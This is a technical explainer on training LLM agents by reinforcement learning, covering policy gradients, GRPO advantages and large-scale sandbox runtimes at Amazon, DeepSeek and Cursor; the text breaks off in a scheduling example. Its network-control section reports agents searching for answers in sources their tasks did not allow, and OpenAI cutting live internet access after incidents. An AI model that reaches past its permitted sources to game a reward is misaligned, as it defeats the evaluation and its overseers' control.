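# Training AI agents by reinforcement learning on large-scale experience: runtimes, rollouts, and simulated versus real feedback

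## How an agent learns from its own attempts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it writes an action, usually a call to a tool such as a command line or web browser, and reads the result before choosing the next action. Reinforcement learning trains the model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A large training run can include millions of attempts. Developers now use reinforcement learning to turn general-purpose language models into agents that repair software, operate computers and search the web.

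*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the stages by which this method came to be used for language models. Early chatbots learned from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's judgements of which of two replies was better. For mathematics, researchers then replaced the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. Researchers have since applied the same learning rules to tasks in which the model acts many times before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded.

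### From prompt to weight update

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that crashes whenever a user enters 29 February as a date of birth. It receives the bug report, a copy of the program's code, and a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where it can run commands without affecting anything outside. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Composer 2, a coding model from the code-editor company Cursor, works through such a task in a loop. The model can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the code and the web. It might start by searching for the function that parses dates. The search tool returns three file names. The model opens one, changes a line, runs the program, gets an error message, changes the line again, and eventually stops. Real attempts are often much longer. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*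 (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), work led from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports coding runs that often exceed a hundred turns.

When the model stops, a program or model called a verifier gives the result a numerical score. Dong and colleagues run tests on the finished code and assign 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not. Cursor's scoring also considers how succinct the code is and how well it follows good engineering practice. The training software uses the score to change the model's parameters, or weights, and the changed model makes the next attempts.

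The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. The *environment* receives the actions and returns observations, and here it is the sandbox with its files and tools. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, recorded as a sequence of actions and observations. The *reward* is the number from the verifier. Because the model samples its words from probabilities, the same bug report leads to a different rollout each time, and the learning method depends on that variation.

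### The objective and its gradient

Training tries to raise the average reward of the rollouts that the policy produces:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\tau$ for a rollout, $R(\tau)$ for its reward, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a model with those parameters produces that rollout. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value, which is the average over all possible rollouts, weighted by their probability. If the reward is always 0 or 1, $J$ is the success rate.

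To improve $J$, the trainer needs its gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest. The trainer cannot compute this gradient directly, because there are too many possible rollouts to enumerate and the test suite that scores them is an ordinary program that cannot be differentiated. The identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ solves both problems. It turns the gradient of the average reward into an average, over rollouts, of the reward times $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, which the trainer can estimate from a sample of rollouts without differentiating the test suite.

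The second step is to split up the probability of a rollout. Leaving aside the choice of task, it is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the policy chose each action, and the probability that the environment returned each observation. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero and they drop out, which leaves the basic policy gradient:

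$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

In this formula, $t$ numbers the steps, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the model's input at that step (the task plus all earlier actions and observations), and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to that action. Each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely, and the reward determines the size of the change. The trainer then moves the parameters slightly, $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo et al., 2026) gives the rule for agents in this form. If an older version of the model produced the rollouts, the formula needs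 a correction factor called an importance weight.

Because the environment's terms drop out, the trainer needs only a record of what happened and a score, not equations for how a compiler or a website behaves. The same rule therefore works for a terminal, a browser or a conversation with a person.

### Comparison within a group

The formula gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. With rewards of 0 and 1, failed attempts have no weight and every success has the same weight, whether the task was nearly impossible or one the model solves 95% of the time. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the expected reward, reduces the noise. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*. Subtracting a fixed number doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, so raising some must lower others and the baseline's effects cancel on average.

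An earlier method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. According to Shen and colleagues, the critic has to be about as large as the model itself, which roughly doubles memory and computation, and it becomes unstable when rewards are rare or all-or-nothing. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which came out of work on mathematical reasoning in 2024, dispenses with it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. For attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ and group mean $\bar{R}$, the simplest version of the advantage is

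$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

The first row below shows the result if the model tries to fix the 29 February bug four times and only the first and last attempts pass the tests. The other rows show what different outcomes would have given.

| Rewards of the four attempts | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
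| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the update makes the actions in attempts one and four more likely and those in attempts two and three less likely. In the second row, the single success gets more weight than either success in the first row because it is rarer. In the last two rows, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing. This matters little when all four attempts succeed, but it matters more when all four fail, because the model has the most to learn on tasks it always fails.

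GRPO as first published also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread, which would turn the ±0.5 above into ±1. Cursor leaves this step out, and so do Dong and colleagues. Cursor objects that when all attempts are equally correct, the division magnifies trivial differences. For example, if the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, where the last attempt lost a hundredth of a point for being wordy, that attempt's advantage after division is about −1.73, the same as if it had failed outright with a reward of 0.

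Both versions give the same advantage to every token (word or word fragment) that the model wrote in a rollout. If the agent opened six irrelevant files in attempt one before finding the bug, the update reinforces those detours along with the fix. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a main weakness of group methods on long tasks. The hope is that detours appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects cancel out, but this takes many groups.

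### Why training needs so many attempts

If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ attempts in a group end the same way is $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For a task it solves one time in twenty, a group of four is wasted in this way 81% of the time, and a group of sixteen 44% of the time. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that when the pass rate is near zero, one or two lucky attempts supply the entire signal for an update.

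Measurements also show that many attempts produce no training signal. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt 100 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, eight times each. Every attempt failed in 25 groups and succeeded in 14, so only the remaining 61 could provide a training signal. A single group could take up to 240 calls to the model (eight attempts of up to thirty steps), and producing rollouts took about 95% of training time. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that up to 80% of prompts gave no signal when they trained small models to call tools. In their study, however, updating the model took three to five times as much computation as generating the attempts, so the 95% figure likely reflects long, many-step rollouts rather than reinforcement learning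 in general.

Larger groups help less than one might expect. In *SALT*'s (2026) experiments, the number of effectively independent learning signals levelled off as the group grew, because many attempts pushed the parameters in overlapping or opposing directions. *SAPO* (2026) proposes a method that replaces groups with a single rollout per task.

All this stems from a shortage of information. A model that learns by imitating text gets a correction at every token, while a policy gradient gets one number at the end of a rollout. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a rollout can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that each attempt provides roughly one bit of information. For a pass-or-fail reward, one bit is the maximum, reached only when success and failure are equally likely. If one attempt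 in twenty succeeds, the average is below 0.3 bits per attempt.

By the same accounting, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. Its training took 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, or 512 attempts. When Dong and colleagues mixed coding with other kinds of task, each update used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts per prompt, or 25,088 attempts.

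### Three sources of feedback

The agent needs an observation after every action, and this can come from three broad kinds of source. An *executable environment*, such as the container with the date bug, is a sandbox where the agent works on a constructed task and its commands actually run on real software.

A *language world model* is a language model that replaces the software by predicting its responses. It reads the history and the agent's latest action, then writes what the environment would have returned. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one that covers seven domains, including terminals, web search and Android phones. In one example, its instructions specify a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large software package downloads normally but fails to unpack. The model writes the progress bar and the error message without any real package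 or disk.

A *live environment* is a production system, the open web, a physical device or an actual user. Cursor also trains in this kind of environment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes turning the reactions of people who use the editor into rewards and releasing an improved model as often as every five hours. This avoids having to simulate either the computer or the user, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues consider the user much harder to simulate. However, the group comparison requires restarting the same task several times from the same state, which is easy in a sandbox but generally impossible with a person at work, who makes each request only once.

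Authors use "real" and "simulated" differently, so the words don't reliably show which of the three they mean. Jackson and colleagues call Cursor's sandboxes simulated and keep "real" for production use. The Qwen team's "Real RL" includes training in a running terminal, and its "Sim RL" means training against a language world model. The Qwen team reports that adding simulation gave better results than real environments alone, but Cursor would call much of what the team counts as real simulation. Any claim about a sim-to-real gap, the drop in score between training and actual use, therefore depends on how the author defines the two words.

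### Experience and imitation

The best-known case for this kind of training is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay by David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. It argues that imitating human data is running into two limits. Most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model has been used or soon will be, and human data can't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet. Data from an agent's own interactions avoids both limits because it improves as the agent does. The essay's example is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics that started with about 100,000 proofs written by humans over many years and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

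Silver and Sutton also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning based on the consequences of an action. A human expert who rates a plan in advance cannot reward a good strategy that the expert doesn't recognize. Rewards from a test suite are partly grounded, because the tests measure what the code does when it runs, but somebody decided beforehand what to test. Current training falls further short of the continuous stream of experience, lasting months or years, that Silver and Sutton have in mind. The agent with the date bug starts afresh in a new sandbox each time. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue continual learning, as he and Khurram Javed discuss in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

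Training on recorded demonstrations uses the same sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ as the policy gradient, but with the demonstrator's actions in place of the model's own and a weight of 1 on every term. Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator got into, and they contain no negative weights, so the model never learns that something it tends to do is a mistake. However, they also work on tasks the model cannot yet do, where a group of its own attempts would all score 0, which is a good reason to imitate first. Composer 2 went through further training on code and a short round of supervised examples before its reinforcement learning began, and Dong and colleagues also started from models that had already had supervised training.

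Researchers disagree about whether experience teaches a model anything new. Several groups have argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. If so, its average score should rise while its best score out of several tries stays flat. Cursor saw both rise on held-out tasks while training Composer 2. This is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical view, but it comes from a single model, and the earlier model might have found the same solutions with many more tries.

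## Sandboxes that run thousands of attempts at once

Each attempt needs its own computer. If two attempts at the date bug shared one, an edit to the date parser in one attempt would change the code the other was reading, and neither score would be reliable. A single update can use thousands of attempts, so the training system has to supply thousands of separate sandboxes, each with the right code and library versions. The *runtime* creates, runs, resets and deletes these sandboxes, and passes actions and observations between them and the model.

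Three companies have published accounts of the runtimes they use in production. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's, which created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's, which serves about 3 million sandboxes a day from a single group of roughly 160 machines, with about 380,000 running at peak. Cursor's runtime, Anyrun, also runs the company's cloud agents, and according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, each of its clusters manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes.

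### Containers, microVMs and full virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in whether they share a kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A container has its own view of the file system and network, but uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. Cursor and DeepSeek both build their microVMs with Firecracker, an open-source program. A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer and can run an operating system such as Android.

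| | Container | MicroVM | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared | Its own | Its own, with a complete operating system |
| Start-up | Fast | Usually slower | Usually slowest |
| Density at DeepSeek | At least 3,200 per machine | At least 800 per machine | Lowest, because each needs the most resources |
| Typical use at DeepSeek | Software engineering, general tool use | Security tasks, computer use | Android, graphics |

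Isolation matters even when no one is attacking, because agents make mistakes. Huang and colleagues report that ordinary agent commands have crashed a kernel, which stops every container using it. DeepSeek limits the damage by running its containers inside larger virtual machines. Amazon's containers share a kernel with other jobs, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that they would withstand an attack from one of those jobs. Giving each sandbox its own microVM there would have required physical servers or nested virtual machines. Cursor gives every sandbox its own Firecracker microVM, which can run a full development environment with a browser and a desktop.

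A microVM can start faster than a container, reversing the usual order, when the runtime copies a saved machine instead of booting a new one. In Amazon's tests, CubeSandbox, an open-source system from Tencent, restored a small microVM from a snapshot in 0.08 seconds, while Sandman took 2.18 seconds to create a somewhat larger container. Memory limits are harder to overcome. The host machine and each microVM may keep separate copies of the same file data, and a microVM does not automatically return memory it has stopped using. In one test, DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40% by letting the microVMs on a machine share a single copy of the file data.

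### Request and placement

Requests for sandboxes come in bursts because a training run starts many attempts together. One group of Amazon's runs averaged 1.8 requests a second but reached 132 in one second when two runs started at the same time. A single DeepSeek job can request 32,000 sandboxes.

A burst of sandbox requests can fail even when thousands of processors are idle. Amazon's runtime uses Kubernetes, widely used software for running containers on a cluster of machines, and every request passes through shared services that check it, choose a machine and assign a network address. One evaluation sent requests without a rate limit, which overloaded the checking service and disrupted other jobs on the cluster. In Amazon's largest group of runs, 12 of 39 had failures of this kind, and only 69.5% of recorded starts across the whole group obtained a sandbox. In the 27 unaffected runs,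 99.7% did. Sandman now limits how fast each job sends requests and resends those the cluster refuses. However, no limit covers all jobs together, so several jobs that each stay within their own limits could still overload the cluster.

Choosing a machine for a sandbox depends on memory and network addresses as well as free processors. At Amazon's usual size for coding tasks (two processors and 8 GiB of memory), one common type of machine has enough processors for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. Network addresses can also run short. Amazon's engineers created two batches of 1,000 sandboxes at the same rate, one with Kubernetes' default placement and one with instructions to spread the sandboxes across machines. The default put up to 65 sandboxes on one machine, and 254 failed to get an address at the first try. With spreading, no machine received more than three, and every sandbox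 got an address at the first try. All the sandboxes in both batches eventually started, but the slowest 1% took at least 57 seconds with the default and at least 8 seconds with spreading. The engineers compared only one pair of batches, so changes in the cluster between them may explain part of the difference.

DeepSeek's placement service picks a few suitable machines at random and chooses the least loaded of them. If it always picked the emptiest machine in the cluster, a burst of requests would all go to the same machine before the load figures updated. The chosen machine runs its own check and can reject the request, in which case the service tries another. Anyrun schedules by live readings of processor, memory and disk load, because a sandbox often uses far more resources while starting than later.

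### From creation to the first command

The new sandbox needs an operating system, libraries and the code to work on, which are packaged as an *image*. In Amazon's records, creating a sandbox took a median of 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds when it had to fetch it.

DeepSeek has too many images to keep them all on every machine. The images and other environment files used in one week totaled more than 130 terabytes, and within a job the typical container image served only three sandboxes. In a sample of images, programs read only 4% to 13% of the data, so DSec starts a sandbox before its image has arrived and fetches each part from shared storage when a program first reads it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes this way, compared with over an hour when each machine downloaded complete images first.

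DSec also keeps the operating system, the task's code and the agent's tools in separate layers, which it stacks when a sandbox starts. Updating a tool then changes one layer instead of every image that contains the tool. Because the layers are ready-made, each sandbox also avoids unpacking its own archive of files, which cut completion time from 79 minutes to 45 in another test.

A sandbox that has started may still be unable to run a command, so the runtime has to test it before handing it over. This is why creation rates and waiting times can give very different impressions of the same system. The published figures for the three runtimes measure different points in the process:

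| Runtime | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anyrun | Over 500 a second per cluster | Sandboxes scheduled onto machines |
| DSec | Over 5,000 a second | Sandboxes created |
| Sandman | 10,000 in 308 seconds, or about 32 a second | Sandboxes that have run a first command |

Sandman's figure comes from a controlled test on 40 dedicated machines. Sixteen programs together asked for 10,000 sandboxes at once. Their settings allowed a combined 320 creation requests a second, so all the requests could have gone out in about half a minute, but half the sandboxes were usable only after 116 seconds and all of them after 308. A scheduling rate measures how fast a system can accept and place work, while a training run also has to wait for the slower steps that follow. The table therefore does not rank the three systems, which also run on different hardware.

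Requests can also wait before a sandbox is created. In Amazon's placement experiment, spreading made the slowest starts much faster, but the median time from request to readiness fell only from 61.8 to 56.2 seconds. In both batches, the typical request had already spent 50 seconds in the queue that limits the creation rate.

How fast a system creates one sandbox doesn't reliably predict how fast it creates thousands. Agent-sandbox, an open-source manager for Kubernetes, created single sandboxes faster than Sandman did (1.45 seconds against 2.18). But in the 10,000-request burst, its default settings produced only 1,124 usable sandboxes. After Amazon's engineers added rate limits, retries and spreading, it delivered all 10,000 in 547 seconds, compared with 308 for Sandman. These figures may overstate Sandman's advantage, because its developers put more effort into tuning it. In repeated runs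 with other settings, the times the two systems took to deliver every requested sandbox overlapped.

At its peak, Sandman ran 11,858 sandboxes at once, but each had only a tenth of a processor, 128 MiB of memory and a small image that was already on the machine. The usual coding sandbox has twenty times the processor share and 64 times the memory. The peak shows that the scheduling and address systems can handle that many sandboxes, but not that the cluster could run as many real coding tasks.

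### Tool calls, pauses and copies

Once a sandbox is running, it mostly waits for the model. In sampled Amazon runs, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model to generate its next action. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor time they requested, so DSec allocates far more processor time than its machines have, which is how thousands of containers fit on one machine.

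The risk is that many sandboxes become busy at once. In a test by Huang and colleagues, a chess-playing agent's steps took 45% longer when background work used half the machine's capacity. Giving the agent priority and keeping unrelated work off its processor cores reduced the slowdown to 17%. Such delays can affect learning as well as cost, because an agent that misses a time limit, such as one for a chess move, may get a low reward for a good decision. Amazon avoids the problem by reserving all the processor time and memory that each sandbox requests, but most of that capacity goes unused.

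The tool calls themselves add delays. In Amazon's tests, a command that does nothing took a median of 2 milliseconds in Sandman and 203.5 milliseconds in OpenSandbox, another open-source system. Over 150 calls, that adds up to 0.3 seconds in Sandman and about 30 seconds in OpenSandbox. Sandman keeps one command-line session open between calls, so the agent stays in the directory it last changed to, and programs it started in the background keep running.

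Commands can also run forever, leave other programs running or print output without end. Sandman stops a command that exceeds its time limit, along with most of the programs it started, and limits how much output it stores. It does not resend the command, because the first attempt may already have changed some files. An earlier version could report a failed command as successful, and the agent would then have continued from a false observation. Yan and colleagues could not determine how often this happened during the 122 runs.

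Some runtimes can save the state of a sandbox and copy it. Anyrun can copy both the disk and the memory, so the copy continues exactly where the original was, with the same programs running. It tries to place the copy on the same machine and otherwise moves the state to one with room. Cursor uses snapshots so that, if a long attempt is interrupted by a failure, the training system can rebuild the sandbox and pass it to the verifier without repeating the whole attempt. DSec can save the changes to a sandbox's disk as a reusable environment, which lets agents build environments for other agents.

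DeepSeek's runtime must also handle interruptions to training, because its GPU cluster routinely stops one job to make room for another. In earlier versions, the *agent loop*, the program that sends the model's actions to the sandbox and returns the results, ran inside the GPU job. An interruption destroyed the loop but left the sandbox running with its edited files. To recover, the system went through a log of past commands and reused their recorded results, because rerunning a command could change the files again.

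Starting with its V4.1 model, DeepSeek moved the agent loop out of the GPU job and into DSec. The agent's software and tools run in one sandbox, and a separate container manages that sandbox and the attempt. Together they hold the attempt's complete state, so a restarted GPU job only has to reconnect.

Sandboxes waiting for an interrupted job would still take up memory, so the training system signals DSec to pause them. DSec pauses a container by freezing its programs and moving much of their memory to disk. It pauses a microVM by saving its memory and running state in a snapshot, then shutting the microVM down. A paused sandbox resumes automatically at the next request. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much computing time this saves, but the benefit should be largest for long attempts. DeepSeek's sandboxes last a median of about 16 minutes, but the longest 1% last more than three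 hours.

### Scoring and deletion

When Amazon's agent finishes, the training system extracts its changes to the code, applies them in a fresh sandbox made from the same image, and runs the tests there. This keeps leftover files and programs from affecting the score, but it requires more sandboxes. In the largest group of runs, the attempts used about 720,000 sandboxes. Scoring used more, about 1.15 million, because the system sometimes scored an attempt twice.

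The scoring sandbox's settings can change the reward. Yan and colleagues tested the known correct solutions to 500 programming tasks under different conditions. Fifteen solutions passed under some conditions and failed under others, in 11 cases because internet access was blocked. An agent that wrote the same correct code could therefore get a reward of 0. The scoring software now checks settings such as memory, time limits and network access before it runs the tests. If it detects an infrastructure failure, it tries again instead of recording a zero.

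Cleaning a used sandbox would use fewer resources than creating a new one, but the cleaning can easily miss something. Amazon's engineers tested this with 787 scorings, some in sandboxes where they had deliberately left traces of earlier work. Resetting only the code produced 64 wrong results. A more thorough check, which also compared installed packages, system files and running programs with a record of the original state, produced none. Reuse saved less than it might seem, because cleaned sandboxes kept their processors and memory reserved while they waited for the next use.

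Deletion can fail when the program that requested a sandbox stops waiting too early. If it retries after 30 seconds, for example, the cluster may already have accepted the first request. The cluster then creates two sandboxes, but the program tracks only one. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the job ended, at least 4,181 more than the number of agents. Sandman now tracks every accepted request until it completes, even if the requester is no longer waiting, and either deletes the late sandbox or keeps it for another attempt.

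A time limit provides a backup. DSec deletes sandboxes when their time runs out, but a long limit lets abandoned ones remain until then. When Amazon's engineers tested OpenSandbox with a four-hour limit instead of the default ten minutes, 191 sandboxes were still running after they had cancelled 215 requests.

### What the infrastructure costs

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the delay that the runtime itself adds to an attempt. They divide the time for an attempt with $S$ actions into four parts:

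$$T = T_{\text{create}} + T_{\text{ready}} + \sum_{i=1}^{S} T_{\text{action},i} + T_{\text{orchestration}}$$

The terms stand for creating the sandbox, making it ready, running each action, and coordinating these steps. The total excludes the time the model takes to think and the time taken to compute the reward. The researchers ran the same fixed commands in a single container, a commercial hosted sandbox, a container managed by Kubernetes, and a cloud virtual machine, repeating each test 100 times.

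On a minimal task, cold-start times, for sandboxes created from nothing, differed by up to 110-fold, with the hosted sandbox fastest and the cloud virtual machine slowest. When the task included copying a code repository, changing it and running tests, the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox, because the useful work made up more of the total time.

Attempts with 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest option and 42.5 on the slowest. Running $N$ attempts of $L$ seconds each takes $NL/3600$ worker-hours, where a worker is one process that runs attempts. A million attempts would take 6,495 worker-hours on the fastest option and 11,811 on the slowest, or 1.8 times as many. All five authors work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, so independent measurements would be useful.

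The 1.8-fold figure probably overstates the effect on a real training run, because the test commands ran one after another with no model between them, whereas Amazon's sandboxes spent most of their time waiting for the model. The 19-second difference is also small compared with DeepSeek's median sandbox lifetime of about 16 minutes. The effect on the budget looks modest too, since Yan and colleagues estimate that in three of Amazon's groups of runs, sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4% as much as the GPUs at list prices.

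Faster start-up does not always make training faster either. Amazon tried keeping scoring sandboxes running before they were needed, which cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but raised reserved processor time to about 2.5 times its previous level. Three pairs of training runs showed no clear gain in speed after the first update. Amazon's trainer continues with other finished attempts while some wait for sandboxes, which can hide much of the delay. Sandman therefore creates sandboxes on demand by default.

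### Lighter designs

Several research groups have tried to reduce the work each sandbox requires. *NitroBox* replaces the container software Docker with a system built for reinforcement learning. Docker manages its containers through a central background program, which can slow things down when many start together. NitroBox makes each sandbox independent and drops features for separating different customers. New sandboxes share their original files and store only the changes, a technique called copy-on-write. NitroBox can also save programs while they are running, so that several attempts can branch from the saved point.

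NitroBox creates sandboxes 10.6 times as fast as Docker, resets them 24.6 times as fast and deletes them 19.1 times as fast. With 32 sandboxes running at a time, it shortened the training of a 32-billion-parameter coding model from 40.6 hours to 28.4, with no change in the share of tasks solved. This 30% reduction is much smaller than the sandbox speedups because other steps take up most of the training time.

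*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs attempts without containers. Each attempt gets a private directory, and two standard Linux features (mount namespaces and the `chroot` command) make it look like the whole file system. The system stores a compressed set of Python libraries, typically about 100 MB, and the project's code, instead of a complete image for every task. For one collection of 50,000 tasks, this reduced storage from 295 GB to 13.5 GB. Preparing a sandbox took about 24 seconds instead of 90, and models trained with and without containers reached similar scores.

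The method suits Python projects that need little else from the operating system. The researchers kept only the tasks that worked with a standard installation, which were about 20,000 of the 50,000. They recommend ordinary containers for tasks with stricter requirements.

Computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs, have a different problem because the applications are large and slow to start. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) starts each application once and shares it between attempts. Each attempt keeps its own data, so two agents in the same online shop use one running copy of the shop's software but have separate databases, login sessions and files. Resetting an attempt replaces its private data and leaves the application running.

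The researchers compared this design with Docker on three sets of tasks, with eight environments running at a time:

| Tasks | Throughput | Memory per environment | Added storage per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 2.22 times higher | 2,103 to 464 MiB | 6,757 to 13 MiB |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 6.20 times higher | 1,745 to 190 MiB | 6,504 to 13 MiB |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 3.08 times higher | 2,654 to 837 MiB | 63 to 29 MiB |

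They did not test the maximum number of environments a machine could hold, so the memory savings do not translate directly into a number of extra attempts.

Attempts can safely share an application only if the system keeps each attempt's data completely separate. If a reset takes effect while an earlier action is still running, the action may read a mixture of old and new data. This happened in all 100 trials when the researchers removed the step that waits for running actions to finish, and in none when they kept it.

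A small model trained in CUA-Sandbox scored 26.0% on OSWorld, about the same as the 25.5% for one trained with Docker. But when the researchers tested four existing models without further training, all four scored higher in CUA-Sandbox than in Docker on every set of tasks. One scored 34.4% on OSWorld in CUA-Sandbox and 24.4% in Docker. A ten-point difference for the same model on the same tasks suggests that the two environments do not behave identically.

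### Network control

Many programming tasks need the internet, for example to download a library. An open connection also lets an agent affect outside systems or find a published solution to its task. DeepSeek has observed agents looking for answers in sources the task was not meant to allow, and this may not be visible from the score alone.

Cursor sends all internet traffic from its sandboxes through a filtering service that applies rules to each request and removes sensitive information from the headers. Programs in the sandbox need no special settings, so they behave much as they would on a developer's computer. DSec uses a list of permitted destinations for each task and can change the list between stages of the task. For example, it can allow the main Python package repository while blocking the JavaScript one.

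Amazon blocks all outgoing connections from its coding sandboxes. Yan and colleagues at Amazon found that this setting has to be tested as well as switched on. In one check, six sandboxes were labeled as cut off from the internet, but the software had not installed the block, and all six could connect. Sandman now applies the label only with the block in place. Incoming connections also need to be controlled, because another program on the cluster could otherwise alter a scoring sandbox and change the reward. Adding both protections raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

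In October 2026 OpenAI ended live internet access during the training of its most advanced models, which now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). The decision followed a series of incidents, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company made the decision because of the current limits of alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), monitoring, and internet security. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) presents sandboxes as the main safeguard during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model. A stored copy lets an agent practise finding and reading pages without reaching the live sites, though it is less realistic.

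## Scheduling rollouts to keep the hardware busy

Sandboxes cost little compared with the GPUs that run and train the model, so most of the money a badly scheduled run wastes goes to idle GPUs. Some GPUs generate rollouts, and others, known as the trainer, compute the weight updates. The trainer needs finished rollouts, and the rollout GPUs need the trainer's new weights.

In a *synchronous* schedule, the model finishes a whole batch of attempts, and the trainer then updates the weights before the next batch begins. In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that this left the trainer's GPUs idle for 49.5% of each cycle on coding tasks. An *asynchronous* schedule lets new attempts run while the trainer works on earlier ones.

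### The slowest attempt

A synchronous update can't start until the last attempt ends, and attempts vary widely in length. Two attempts at the same bug may begin with the same edit, but one passes the tests at once while the other needs several more rounds of correction. *HEDDLE* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that the slowest attempt in a batch can take more than four times as long as the median one. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production run at Alibaba in which the attempt with the most turns always had over 40 times the average number.

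The Heddle paper expresses the time for a batch as

$$T_{\text{batch}} = \max_i \left( T_{\text{queue},i} + N_i \, t \, \alpha_i + T_{\text{tool},i} \right)$$

For attempt $i$, $T_{\text{queue},i}$ is the time spent waiting for a GPU, $N_i$ is the number of tokens the model writes, and $T_{\text{tool},i}$ is the time its tools take. Generating a token takes $t$ seconds on an otherwise idle GPU, and $\alpha_i$ is the slowdown from sharing the GPU with other attempts. Because of the maximum, the batch takes as long as its slowest attempt, so speeding up only the others doesn't make it finish sooner.

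Ordinary tool calls do limited harm because a GPU can work on other attempts while one waits for a tool, but failures cause longer delays. When Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on coding tasks, a cycle took 366 seconds on average, and the model's generation took only 54% of that time. The average rose to 513 seconds in cycles where sandboxes failed to start in time. Alibaba's production runs had such failures about once in ten cycles. Some systems add further delay by moving all attempts forward together, so every attempt waits for the slowest tool call before the model writes its next action. This lengthened rollouts by up to 21.3%.

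### An example with eight attempts

In this invented example, a system runs one attempt in each of the eight slots on its rollout GPUs. The attempts take 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 12 and 28 minutes, 80 minutes in total, and the trainer needs 8 minutes to process a batch of eight attempts.

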